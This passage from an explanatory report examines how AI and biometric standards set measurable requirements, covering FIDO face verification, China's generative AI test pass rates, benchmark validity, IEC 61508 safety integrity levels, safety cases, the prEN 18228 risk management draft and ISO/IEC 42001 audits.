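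Much of the document defines which events count as errors. FIDO counts a false reject if the camera fails to capture a genuine user in every attempt of a transaction, but it does not count an error if the camera fails to capture somebody wearing a mask, because refusing to capture a mask may be the system's defence. The manufacturer sets the matching threshold but must use the same one for both error rates, so nobody can measure one rate with a lenient threshold and the other with a strict one. A phone that accepts any of several enrolled fingers gives an impostor more chances, and FIDO adjusts for this with 1 − (1 − FAR)^B, where *FAR* is the false accept rate for one finger and *B* is the number of fingers. A reader with a single-finger rate of 1 in 50,000 may enrol five fingers and stay within 1 in 10,000, but a sixth would exceed that limit.

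In its optional test for demographic differences, FIDO allows each group a false reject rate of up to 6 percent, although the overall limit is 5 percent at most of the relevant levels. A group may contain only about 50 people, and FIDO chose the 6 percent limit so that a group would look worse by chance in fewer than 5 percent of cases. This protects manufacturers from false alarms, but a real difference of one or two percentage points could go unnoticed.

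FIDO has no test or numerical limit for injection attacks, in which a fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds a deepfake directly into the software. It requires the manufacturer to document its protections and the laboratory to check the documentation. FIDO says that future versions may include attempts to break in. A certificate therefore combines measured limits on masks with a much weaker assurance about injected video, and a buyer has to read the requirements to learn which assurance applies to each attack.

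### China's pass rates for generative AI

China has applied numerical limits to generative AI, a far less settled technology. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. The figures below come from TC260-003.

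The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five groups. The risks include content that subverts state power, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also prepares at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The assessor draws at least 300 of each. The service must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

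The last limit is a sensible precaution, because a chatbot that refused every question would never produce unacceptable content. Testing it with the bank of harmless questions reveals this failure. The committee thus limited both unacceptable content and refusals of harmless questions. Biometric standards also limit both kinds of error, since a gate that never opened would admit no impostors.

The limits apply to the measured rates, with no margin for sampling error. A service with exactly 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 passes, although the lower bound on its true rate is 88.3 percent. For 285 refusals out of 300, the lower bound is 92.4 percent. These gaps are modest, and there is more doubt about how to interpret the rates.

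There are three reasons to doubt the overall score. First, it is an average, so it can be high even if the service fails on one risk. For many of the 31 risks, the bank needs only 20 questions. If an assessor draws half of a 2,000-question bank, about ten of those 20 will come up, and a service that answers all ten badly can still score 99 percent. Second, the provider writes the questions and knows them in advance. Third, real users keep trying after the first answer. If a service gives an unacceptable answer one time in ten and a user rewords the request ten times, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent, assuming the attempts are independent.

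A service that meets the numerical limits filters a broad range of content that the Chinese authorities regard as harmful, without refusing too many ordinary questions. Two assessors using the same question bank could largely agree on that result. It does not show that the service is safe in a wider sense, because a tasteless joke and instructions for making a poison each count as one failure, and much of what counts as a security risk is political speech that other countries protect. The test also examines only answers, while many of the worries about current systems concern agents that send email, spend money or run code.

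### Whether a test measures the property

A test is *valid* if it measures the property the requirement is about. Suppose most of the urgent X-rays in the hospital's test set came from a portable scanner, because very sick patients cannot walk to the radiology department. Software that had learned to recognise the scanner could score 97 percent while making little use of the lungs in the image. The confidence bounds on that score would be correct, but the score would mostly measure how well the software recognises the scanner.

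In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They found widespread weaknesses in how the benchmarks' creators defined the property being measured, chose the tasks and scored the results. For example, a benchmark may claim to measure "reasoning" or "harmlessness" when its creators never defined the term. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

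Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, a white paper on the AI Act's standards, add that benchmarks often reward matching surface patterns and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. They argue that bias and manipulation depend on context, so a single score is a poor measure of them, and assessors need families of tests with varied scenarios and deliberate attempts to provoke failure. Such tests are good for finding faults, but they make a pass mark harder to define, because the number of failures found depends partly on the testers' inventiveness, which a standard cannot easily specify.

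A test also becomes less valid once its questions are public and enter training data. FIDO's rules address this for software tested remotely by giving the laboratory exclusive access during the test and forbidding the manufacturer to receive or keep the test images. AI standards could adopt similar rules without much difficulty, but someone other than the provider would have to hold the questions, whereas under the Chinese arrangement the provider holds them.

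### Whether laboratories agree

A test is *reproducible* if different laboratories that apply it to the same system get sufficiently similar results. A reproducible test is not necessarily valid. Every laboratory might find that the X-ray software scores 97 percent on the flawed test set, but that score would measure the software's ability to recognise scanners.

Many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, so laboratories cannot expect identical results. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and the seeds that control random choices, and measure a baseline. It would then vary conditions such as hardware or wording to resemble real use, and report how much the result changes. Providers would supply a ready-made environment in which third parties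 could rerun the tests. Before a standard can use this definition, someone has to set limits on the error rate and on how much that rate may vary.

The most direct evidence on agreement comes from joint tests run by government institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run a series of these tests to compare its members' methods. The institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran a pilot in November 2024 on one of Meta's Llama models.

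A second exercise, led by Singapore, tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. According to the network's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five kinds of harm. Human reviewers and a language model acting as judge both graded the answers. The effectiveness of the models' safeguards varied by language, as did the automated judge's agreement with the human reviewers.

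An unreliable automated judge can change whether a model passes. Suppose the requirement is that at least 95 percent of answers be acceptable, and a model answers 6 percent of prompts badly. The model should fail, but if the judge overlooks one bad answer in five, the measured failure rate is 4.8 percent and the model passes. If the judge overlooks a larger share of bad answers in Telugu than in English, the model may appear safer in Telugu when it is actually less safe. Drafters who allow automated grading therefore also need to limit how often the judge may disagree with human reviewers.

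The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led on cybersecurity. The participants concentrated on problems of method and treated the models' scores as secondary, which was reasonable while institutes were still trying to write a common procedure for testing agents. Biometric certification is quite small, and the FIDO Alliance had accredited two laboratories when it launched its face verification programme. But those laboratories already had a common procedure, so they could take the method as given.

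### What the European drafts fix

The European standards for the AI Act must turn "an appropriate level of accuracy" into something an assessor can check. CEN and CENELEC first covered accuracy and robustness in one draft, prEN 18229-2. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions change or something goes wrong. According to the Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025), it offered "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to specific domains or applications. The comment period in Serbia closed in January 2026.

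The committee has since divided the work differently. By July 2026 the number prEN 18229-2 belonged to a standard on transparency, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Part 4 of the series now covers accuracy, and work on it began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry by the German standards body DIN. A separate DIN entry gives the same start date for Part 5, which covers robustness. The European Commission had asked for standards on both accuracy and robustness by 31 August 2025.

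StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the new Part 4 as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". A standard with that scope can hardly set a limit such as 95 percent, because no single figure suits both an X-ray sorter and software that ranks job applicants. It would let the provider set the level, as the European Commission's request allows.

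prEN 18281, a more technical draft on evaluation methods for computer vision, specifies much more. It defines nearly forty measures, most of them with a formula, and requires all quantitative measures to be computed in a fully reproducible way. Where some classes are much rarer than others, users must apply balanced accuracy or another established correction, so a gate that opens for everybody would no longer appear accurate.

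Detection accuracy, one of these measures, depends on how much overlap counts as a match. The developer of a pedestrian detector compares the boxes the software draws with boxes marking the pedestrians' true positions. The score is TP / (TP + FN + FP), where *TP* is the number of boxes that match a pedestrian, *FN* the number of pedestrians missed and *FP* the number of boxes that match nobody. A box matches if its overlap with the true box, measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, reaches a set threshold. Suppose the software draws 100 boxes for 100 pedestrians. If the threshold is 0.5 and 90 boxes reach it, the score is 90 / (90 + 10 + 10), or 82 percent. If the threshold is 0.75 and only 70 boxes reach it, the same output scores 70 / (70 + 30 + 30), or 54 percent. The draft's definition gives 0.5 as the typical threshold but does not require it.

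Expected calibration error measures whether software that is 80 percent confident is right 80 percent of the time. The result depends on how many groups the tester sorts the predictions into. The draft obliges users to report the number of groups but does not set it. This obligation is in a note, where ISO/IEC's drafting rules do not allow requirements, so a later version may have to move it. The overview recommends, but does not require, that test data be statistically representative of real conditions. The draft also has a clause on test resources, including the size and diversity of the data.

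The draft acknowledges that its measures apply to one moment and one set of test conditions and do not guarantee stable performance at other times or under other conditions. For robustness it refers readers to prEN 18229-2, which is now the number of the transparency standard. There is time to correct the reference, since the catalogue entry for *Artificial Intelligence* gives March 2027 as the planned publication date.

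The draft would give providers prescribed formulas but let them choose among the measures based on the system's use and the consequences of error. It does not cover acceptance limits. Bisconti and Galisai defend separating methods from limits because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in software that supports diagnosis. They want general standards to supply the methods and sector standards to supply the limits. A clinical standard, for example, could take a general test and add the minimum share of urgent cases that the software must catch.

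The argument is sound, but it depends on sector standards that have not yet been written. Until they exist, a provider of X-ray software could compute every measure correctly, declare an accuracy of 88 percent and meet the general standard. A hospital could compare that figure with a competitor's, which is an improvement on "appropriately accurate". If the hospital wanted 95 percent, it would have to put that limit in its own contract, along with the number of images and the decision rule.

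## Safety requirements: acceptable risk and the evidence for it

A safety requirement limits the harm that a system's errors do. If a hospital's contract requires X-ray software to sort 95 percent of images correctly, it limits only how often the software errs. Two products that each missort 5 percent would both meet this requirement, but one might delay routine reports and the other might overlook collapsed lungs.

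The committee drafting prEN 18228, the European standard on AI risk management, takes its basic terms from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product safety standards draw. The text reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* defines a *hazard* as a "potential source of harm" and *risk* as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. *Residual risk* is what remains after the provider's control measures are in place. *Acceptable risk* is the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". An engineer can work with the first three definitions, but the fourth depends on social values, which seldom give a numerical limit.

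Suppose a warehouse runs 50 driverless forklift trucks for 4,000 hours a year each. Each truck has a camera and a machine-learning detector that stops it when somebody is in the way. Somebody is in the way about once in ten hours of driving, and the detector recognises the person 99.9 percent of the time. Few vision systems perform better. But the fleet drives 200,000 hours a year, which means 20,000 encounters and 20 misses. If the person fails to jump clear in one miss out of ten, the trucks seriously injure two workers a year. Most of the injured workers may have been kneeling to pick something up, because the detector was trained on pictures of people standing.

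The warehouse could make the trucks much safer by replacing the camera with a laser scanner that stops a truck whenever anything comes within three metres. The trucks would then perform badly, because they would also halt for loose plastic wrap and for each other, and might move a third as many pallets.

### Integrity levels

The usual way to turn an acceptable risk into an engineering requirement comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system performing a protective function, such as stopping a truck. IEC 61508 grades these functions in four safety integrity levels (SILs).

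Suppose the warehouse operator will accept one serious injury in ten million hours of driving, or one every 50 years for the whole fleet. To be cautious, the operator counts every failure to stop for a person as a serious injury. The stopping function must then have a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which puts it in SIL 3.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show the upper limit by testing | Who must assess functional safety, at a minimum |
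|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | An independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | An independent department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | An independent organisation |

These bands apply to functions that run continuously or are needed more than once a year. For a function needed less often, such as an emergency shutdown, IEC 61508 requires the probability of failure on each use to be below 1 in 10 at SIL 1 and below 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4.

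One person comes into the camera's view every ten hours, and the detector misses one person in 1,000, so it fails about 10⁻⁴ times per hour. That is ten times the maximum rate allowed even for SIL 1. To meet the warehouse's target, the detector could miss at most one person in a million.

A SIL also prescribes how engineers must work, because the failure rate alone is of little use for judging software. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can estimate how often from records of similar parts. Software faults are systematic, meaning that they are present from the first day and cause a failure every time the triggering conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore grades development methods by SIL. Tests that execute every statement in the program are "recommended" at SIL 1 and "highly recommended" from SIL 2. From SIL 3 the tests should also cover every branch, and at SIL 4 they should show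 that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. Formal methods, which describe the software mathematically, become highly recommended only at SIL 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended method has to justify the omission.

An assessor of a SIL 3 claim checks a calculation for the hardware and a record of working methods for the software. Both checks are fairly repeatable. But the link between the software methods and the failure rate is based on engineering experience, and nobody has measured it at the strict safety integrity levels.

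### Why testing cannot reach the strict levels

Nobody has measured the failure rate because the test would take too long. If a function fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent after ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ, hours. This is the rule of three with hours in place of trials. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the test would require 30 million hours without a failure, which is about 3,400 years for one truck driving day and night, or 150 years for the warehouse's whole fleet. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. At the limit for SIL 4, all these times are ten times longer.

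The test hours must also be run in conditions that resemble the warehouse where the trucks will work, and the software must stay the same throughout, since a new release could contain a new fault. A manufacturer that updates its detector every quarter would never finish testing any release.

Simulation produces test hours cheaply, but the results depend on how accurately the simulator represents real conditions. For example, if its programmers never modelled a kneeling worker, running more simulated hours will not test how the system responds to one.

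Using two detectors reduces the testing needed only slightly, because their misses can share a cause. If each detector misses one person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million, which is the warehouse's target. Confirming a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes only about 3,000 encounters. But if 5 percent of one detector's misses have a cause that also blinds the other, such as low sun through the loading door, both miss about one person in 20,000. The pair then fails about 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which meets only SIL 1. Confirming that shared causes are rare enough takes nearly as much testing as confirming the original claim.

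Requirements for very rare failures must therefore specify evidence besides tests, such as design analysis, data on component failures, proof that two channels are separate, and records of how the developer worked. Assessors of conventional machinery are familiar with all of these.

### Learned components

Much of that evidence is hard to produce for a detector that learned from examples. IEC 61508 assumes that engineers can write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to a piece of the program, and test that piece. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like to a camera, so the developer trains the detector on pictures instead. Its behaviour then depends on millions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement.

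Coverage tests also lose most of their value for neural networks. A network typically runs the same few operations on every image, so a handful of pictures can execute every statement in the program and give full coverage, even if none of them shows a kneeling worker.

A learned detector can cause harm even when no part has worn out and the code has no errors. The detector missed the kneeling worker because of a gap in its training. The car industry covers such shortcomings in a separate standard, ISO 21448, which it uses alongside its functional safety standard, ISO 26262. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 hardly covers them. Its software tables include artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and mark it as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards.

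The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), covers three ways in which AI and safety functions can be related. AI may be part of the safety function, as with the warehouse's camera. A conventional safety function may guard equipment that AI controls, as when a laser scanner stops a truck whose route a neural network plans. Or engineers may use AI to develop a safety function, for instance by having a language model write the scanner's software.

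The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I is simple enough for developers to apply existing functional safety standards to it. Class II is not, but engineers can identify other methods that give the necessary assurance. For Class III, they cannot identify such methods. A strength of this scheme is that it allows for systems that nobody yet knows how to assess. But a technical report contains no requirements, so no manufacturer can conform to it.

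An AI system is easiest to assess when a conventional function guards it, because the assessor can apply IEC 61508 to the scanner and largely ignore the neural network. Under the standard, developers who do not treat a controller as safety-related may not assume a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, and the guard has to provide the rest of the protection. However, this arrangement needs a simple signal of danger and a safe state to retreat to. An aircraft in flight cannot stop as a truck can, and no scanner can detect that a recruitment system is about to reject an applicant unfairly. A guard also reduces performance, as the plastic wrap example showed.

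ISO and IEC are turning the report into technical specifications, the TS 22440 series. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing general standards do not fully cover safety-critical AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 worked examples. The German project entry for Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a companion to the functional safety standards, so a manufacturer would still need IEC 61508 or its equivalent. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In July 2026 Portail Qualité still listed the whole series as under development.

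The car industry is further ahead. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, was published in December 2024. It explains how developers can derive safety requirements for a learned component from those of the vehicle, specify and check the data, and argue that the remaining errors are tolerable. A publicly available specification (PAS) is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full international standard, and ISO may soon reorganise this one. ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), a list of new projects, records two proposals from February 2026 for a Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements.

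ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general limit on how often a detector may miss a pedestrian, so the developer has to derive a limit for the specific vehicle and justify it.

### Safety cases

A complete defence of this kind is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The truck manufacturer might claim that its trucks injure a worker less than once in ten million hours in warehouses with level floors and trained staff. It would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the scanner detects anything taller than 20 centimetres, that the brakes stop a loaded truck within two metres, and that nobody can enter the aisles from above. It would support each smaller claim with a test report, a calculation or an inspection record, and explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one.

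UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets requirements for the safety cases of autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles. The requirements apply to the argument that a product is safe, and the standard does not prescribe a design, a test with a pass mark, or a level of safety. The argument must address a long list of topics, including unusual road users, sensor faults, maintenance, training data, and misuse. Some topics are mandatory, but the developer may omit others if it gives a written reason. The developer must also choose indicators to monitor once the product is in use, and an independent assessor checks the safety case against the standard.

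UL 4600 is close to a management requirement, one of the kinds of regulation described earlier. A vehicle maker that conforms has argued in full that its vehicle meets a level of safety that the maker chose, so a reader who wants to know how safe the vehicle is must look up that level.

Critics doubt that different assessors would reach the same verdict on such an argument, because there is no measurement to repeat. One assessor may find the evidence about kneeling workers sufficient and another may want a further study, without either having misread the standard. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson also argued, in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

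The loss of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, lends some support to both complaints. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. An independent adviser had supported the aircraft's safety case. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the relevant dangers, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. He and the adviser reached opposite conclusions about the same document, although he had the advantage of knowing about the fire.

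Defenders of safety cases, among them Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, reply that a fixed test covers only the hazards its writers thought of. Suppose a standard required forklift trucks to stop for a standing dummy in all of 1,000 trials. Laboratories would agree on the results, but a truck that could not detect kneeling workers could still pass. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases for a similar reason. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators show how they control the major hazards of their own installations, because complying with detailed rules had not led them to look for these hazards.

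Both sides' criticisms of the other's method are right. The dummy test is reproducible but is not a valid measure of safety, while the safety case addresses safety itself but produces a much less reproducible verdict. A safety case can, however, include fixed tests. If the standard prescribes a procedure, a limit and a decision rule for each known hazard, assessors will agree on those parts. They will need judgement only to decide what the list leaves out, and the critics' point about assessors still applies in full to that decision.

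The indicators in UL 4600 help with the remaining problem because they allow later evidence to test the argument. If the manufacturer claims that its trucks fail to detect one person in a million, the warehouse should have about one such failure in 50 years. A failure in the first month would be a strong reason to reject the claim, even if the assessor had found the argument convincing. This works less well for accidents so severe that even one would be unacceptable.

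### What the European draft requires

The AI Act also makes the acceptability of risk a matter of judgement. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for companies that use language models to select job applicants. One of these questions, "How do you define 'acceptable residual risk'?", leaves the definition to the company.

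prEN 18228 is the standard meant to support this article. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft that national standards bodies received for comment in May 2026, obliges providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it sets no acceptable levels of its own. The draft's sentence on this comes almost unchanged from ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard for that industry, ISO 14971.

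The provider must set these criteria for the system's intended purpose and for reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then identifies the hazards, estimates the risks, compares them with the criteria and reduces those that are too high. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE that predates the May draft, describes a fixed order for doing this: the provider should first make the design inherently safer, then add protective measures, and rely on user information and training only as a last resort. For example, a truck maker would first lower the top speed, then fit a scanner, and only then put up warning signs.

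The provider then judges the residual risk, first for each hazard and then as a whole. The overall judgement is needed because small risks add up. A truck with ten hazards, each just below 10⁻⁷ per hour, injures people at a rate of nearly 10⁻⁶ per hour. According to VDE, if the overall residual risk is acceptable, the provider documents it and describes it in the instructions for use. If it is not, the provider may not put the system on the market.

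An assessor can check most of this by confirming that the criteria exist and that the file shows a comparison for every hazard. But two manufacturers could both follow the process faithfully while one accepts a serious injury every ten million hours and the other accepts one every 100,000. The second manufacturer's trucks could then injure 100 times as many people. An assessor has grounds for objecting to the second figure, because the draft holds providers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" and its definition of acceptable risk refers to society's values. The assessor must again judge how far from common practice a figure has to be before objecting.

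Lawmakers have used more definite formulas, with mixed results. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this unworkable, especially on a narrow reading, and argued for reasonableness instead. The truck's maker, for example, could always reduce the risk further by lowering the truck's speed, and would fully meet the requirement only when the truck no longer moved. The final text requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" through design and development, which has some of the same problem.

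British safety law requires a company to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means it may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the AI Act's acceptable residual risk in light of this test. The University of York's *Risk acceptance*, guidance on approving robots and autonomous systems, cites ALARP as an example of very clear criteria. That seems generous, since somebody still has to decide when a cost is grossly disproportionate. British inspectors and courts can compare a new case with decades of earlier ones, but AI assessors have few to draw on.

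According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of the most advanced general-purpose models usually express their risk criteria as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add particular safeguards. An evaluator can test whether a model has reached a threshold, but the threshold by itself does not determine how much remaining risk is acceptable once the safeguards are in place.

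prEN 18228 adds interference with fundamental rights to Guide 51's definition of harm, and an interference counts even if the person suffers no loss or never notices it. A recruitment system that secretly reads applicants' private messages therefore harms them even if they are all hired. Probability and severity are hard to apply to this kind of harm. The draft distinguishes qualified rights, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions, from absolute rights, which nobody may infringe in any circumstances. An acceptable rate of infringement makes no sense for an absolute right, and for a qualified right the legal conditions matter more than the frequency. An annex discusses how to set criteria for such cases, but it is informative, so a provider need not follow it to conform.

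The text may still change. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* put the close of the public enquiry at the end of July 2026, but DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

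## Requirements for the organisation and requirements for the system

Under the European drafts, a provider largely chooses its own accuracy limits and level of acceptable risk. Whether it chooses well depends on who in the company sets the limits, who can overrule them, and what happens when a customer complains. A *management system standard* sets requirements for these working methods rather than for a particular product, so the certificate describes the organisation.

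### What auditors examine under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international management system standard for AI. According to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, a draft European adoption, it is intended for organisations that provide or use AI-based products and services. A hospital can therefore seek a certificate, as can the company that makes its X-ray software. Konfirmity's *ISO 42001* names AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft among the certificate holders. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and check and improve its own work. An annex lists 38 controls in nine areas, such as data governance and the AI life cycle, according to the same source. The organisation decides which controls it needs and records its choices in a *statement of applicability*.

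ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for certifiers (ISO/IEC, 2025). An auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year's experience related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training, but the members of an audit team may pool some of their technical knowledge. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, carry out their internal audits or outsource the certification audit. Before the audit, the client must report any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, that it cannot show the auditors. If the certifier cannot audit adequately without this information, the audit must wait until the client grants access.

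The audit has two stages, as set out in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist in which NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, reproduces the applicable clauses. In stage 1, the auditors study the documents to understand how the client has designed its management system. In stage 2, they check whether that system works in practice and whether the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They must also determine whether the client has identified the controls it needs, based on its risk assessment, and has achieved its objectives.

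Auditors must interview staff, observe work and read records. They may use other methods, but these clauses do not require them to run the AI system. For example, an auditor might pick three releases of the X-ray software and check the records for each one to see who approved the accuracy limit, what the test results were and who signed the release. The audit report must include a disclaimer that the auditors looked only at a sample of the information.

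The people who decide on the certificate must not be the ones who did the audit. If the auditors found a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected it, but for a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each of the first two.

### How long the audit takes and what the certificate says

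The length of an audit depends mainly on how many people work on AI. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide by an audit firm, gives figures that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. If an organisation designs, builds and deploys its own AI products, its audit starts at 5 auditor days for up to ten people working on AI and at 13 days for 126 to 175 people. If it only uses AI, the audit starts at 3.5 days for the smaller group and 9 days for the larger. The headcount includes contractors and converts part-time work into full-time equivalents.

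Headcount is a reasonable guide to how much procedure there is to audit, but a poor guide to how much harm the product can do. A company with eight employees might sell X-ray software to 300 hospitals. NSAI, the Irish standards body, adjusts the base time for the characteristics of the organisation and its AI systems, which should help, but five days still leaves little time to test the software independently. A company that uses AI agents for most of its programming may also get a shorter base time because it employs fewer people, although it has just as much code to control.

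The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services", so the company may not put a certification mark on its X-ray software on the basis of this audit. ISO/IEC also distinguish between the organisation and its products in the rules on certifiers' insurance, which require cover for damage that results from a client's breach of its organisational obligations and note that this is not product liability.

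Another assessor can conclude from the certificate that, in the sample the auditors saw, the company had suitable procedures and followed them. This helps somebody evaluating the X-ray software, because test records from a company with working version control deserve more trust. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore allows a product certification scheme to use the management certificate to avoid duplicate work. But the certificate gives no information about how often the software overlooks a collapsed lung, and it does not establish that the company obeys the law. Auditors consider whether the management system enables the company to meet its legal duties, but according to a note in the rules that NABCB reproduces, this is not a legal compliance audit.

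A careful reader would also want the statement of applicability, because it shows which controls the company left out. Certifiers generally have to keep client information confidential, so the reader may have to ask the company for the statement.

### What EN 18286 adds

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, but ISO/IEC 42001 was not written for that purpose. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard was not fully aligned with the Act. CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286:2026. It was the first standard completed in support of the Act and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

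The details below come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that national standards bodies received for comment. The published version may differ in places, including in Annex ZA.

The European draft differs from ISO/IEC 42001 mainly in who sets the goals. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own objectives for AI, within the law and its customers' expectations. The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, which a note specifies as compliance with the AI Act. This definition leaves out customer satisfaction, which is central to the general quality standard ISO 9001.

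A maker of X-ray software would begin by listing the legal requirements that apply to it and deciding how to meet each one. It could use harmonised standards, common specifications adopted by the European Commission, other standards or its own technical solution. If it used other standards or its own solution, it would have to justify its choice and give objective evidence that the system meets the legal requirement.

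Next, the company would translate the law into requirements for the software, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, transparency and human oversight. These requirements must be complete, unambiguous, consistent with each other and possible to verify or validate. The company's test procedures must state the test conditions, so that others can reproduce the results, and include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting them. The company thus has to fill in much of the checklist that the airport's contract lacked. However, the draft does not require a decision rule, and it lets the company choose the numbers.

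The draft also covers what happens after the test. The company must make each version traceable, control the data and components it buys, and monitor every system for as long as it is in use. It must report serious incidents within 2 days if they involve critical infrastructure, 10 days if somebody dies and 15 days otherwise. It may describe certain changes in advance, along with the tests and limits that each new version must meet. For example, it could plan to retrain the software every quarter and release the new version only if it still catches enough urgent cases. This makes reassessment more manageable, provided that the assessor examined the plan properly.

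An annex compares the draft with ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause. According to this comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart to the draft's strategy for regulatory compliance or to its chapter on operation and control, which covers suppliers, changes, monitoring and incidents. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, since the drafters took the section on correcting nonconformities largely from ISO/IEC 42001. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could reuse much of its documentation, but would have to add the link to the law.

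### Which legal provisions the standard covers

Annex ZA shows how far this link extends. The table summarises the version in the draft.

| Provision of the AI Act | Subject | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1), except point (g) | The provider's quality management system, including design control, testing procedures, data management, incident reporting and responsibilities | Covered |
| Article 17(1)(g) | Risk management as part of that system | Covered if the provider's risk management complies with Article 9 |
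| Article 17(2) | Adapting the system to the provider's size | Not covered |
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Drawing up technical documentation and keeping it up to date | Covered |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after the system is on the market | Covered |
| Articles 10 and 12 to 15 | Data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Not listed |

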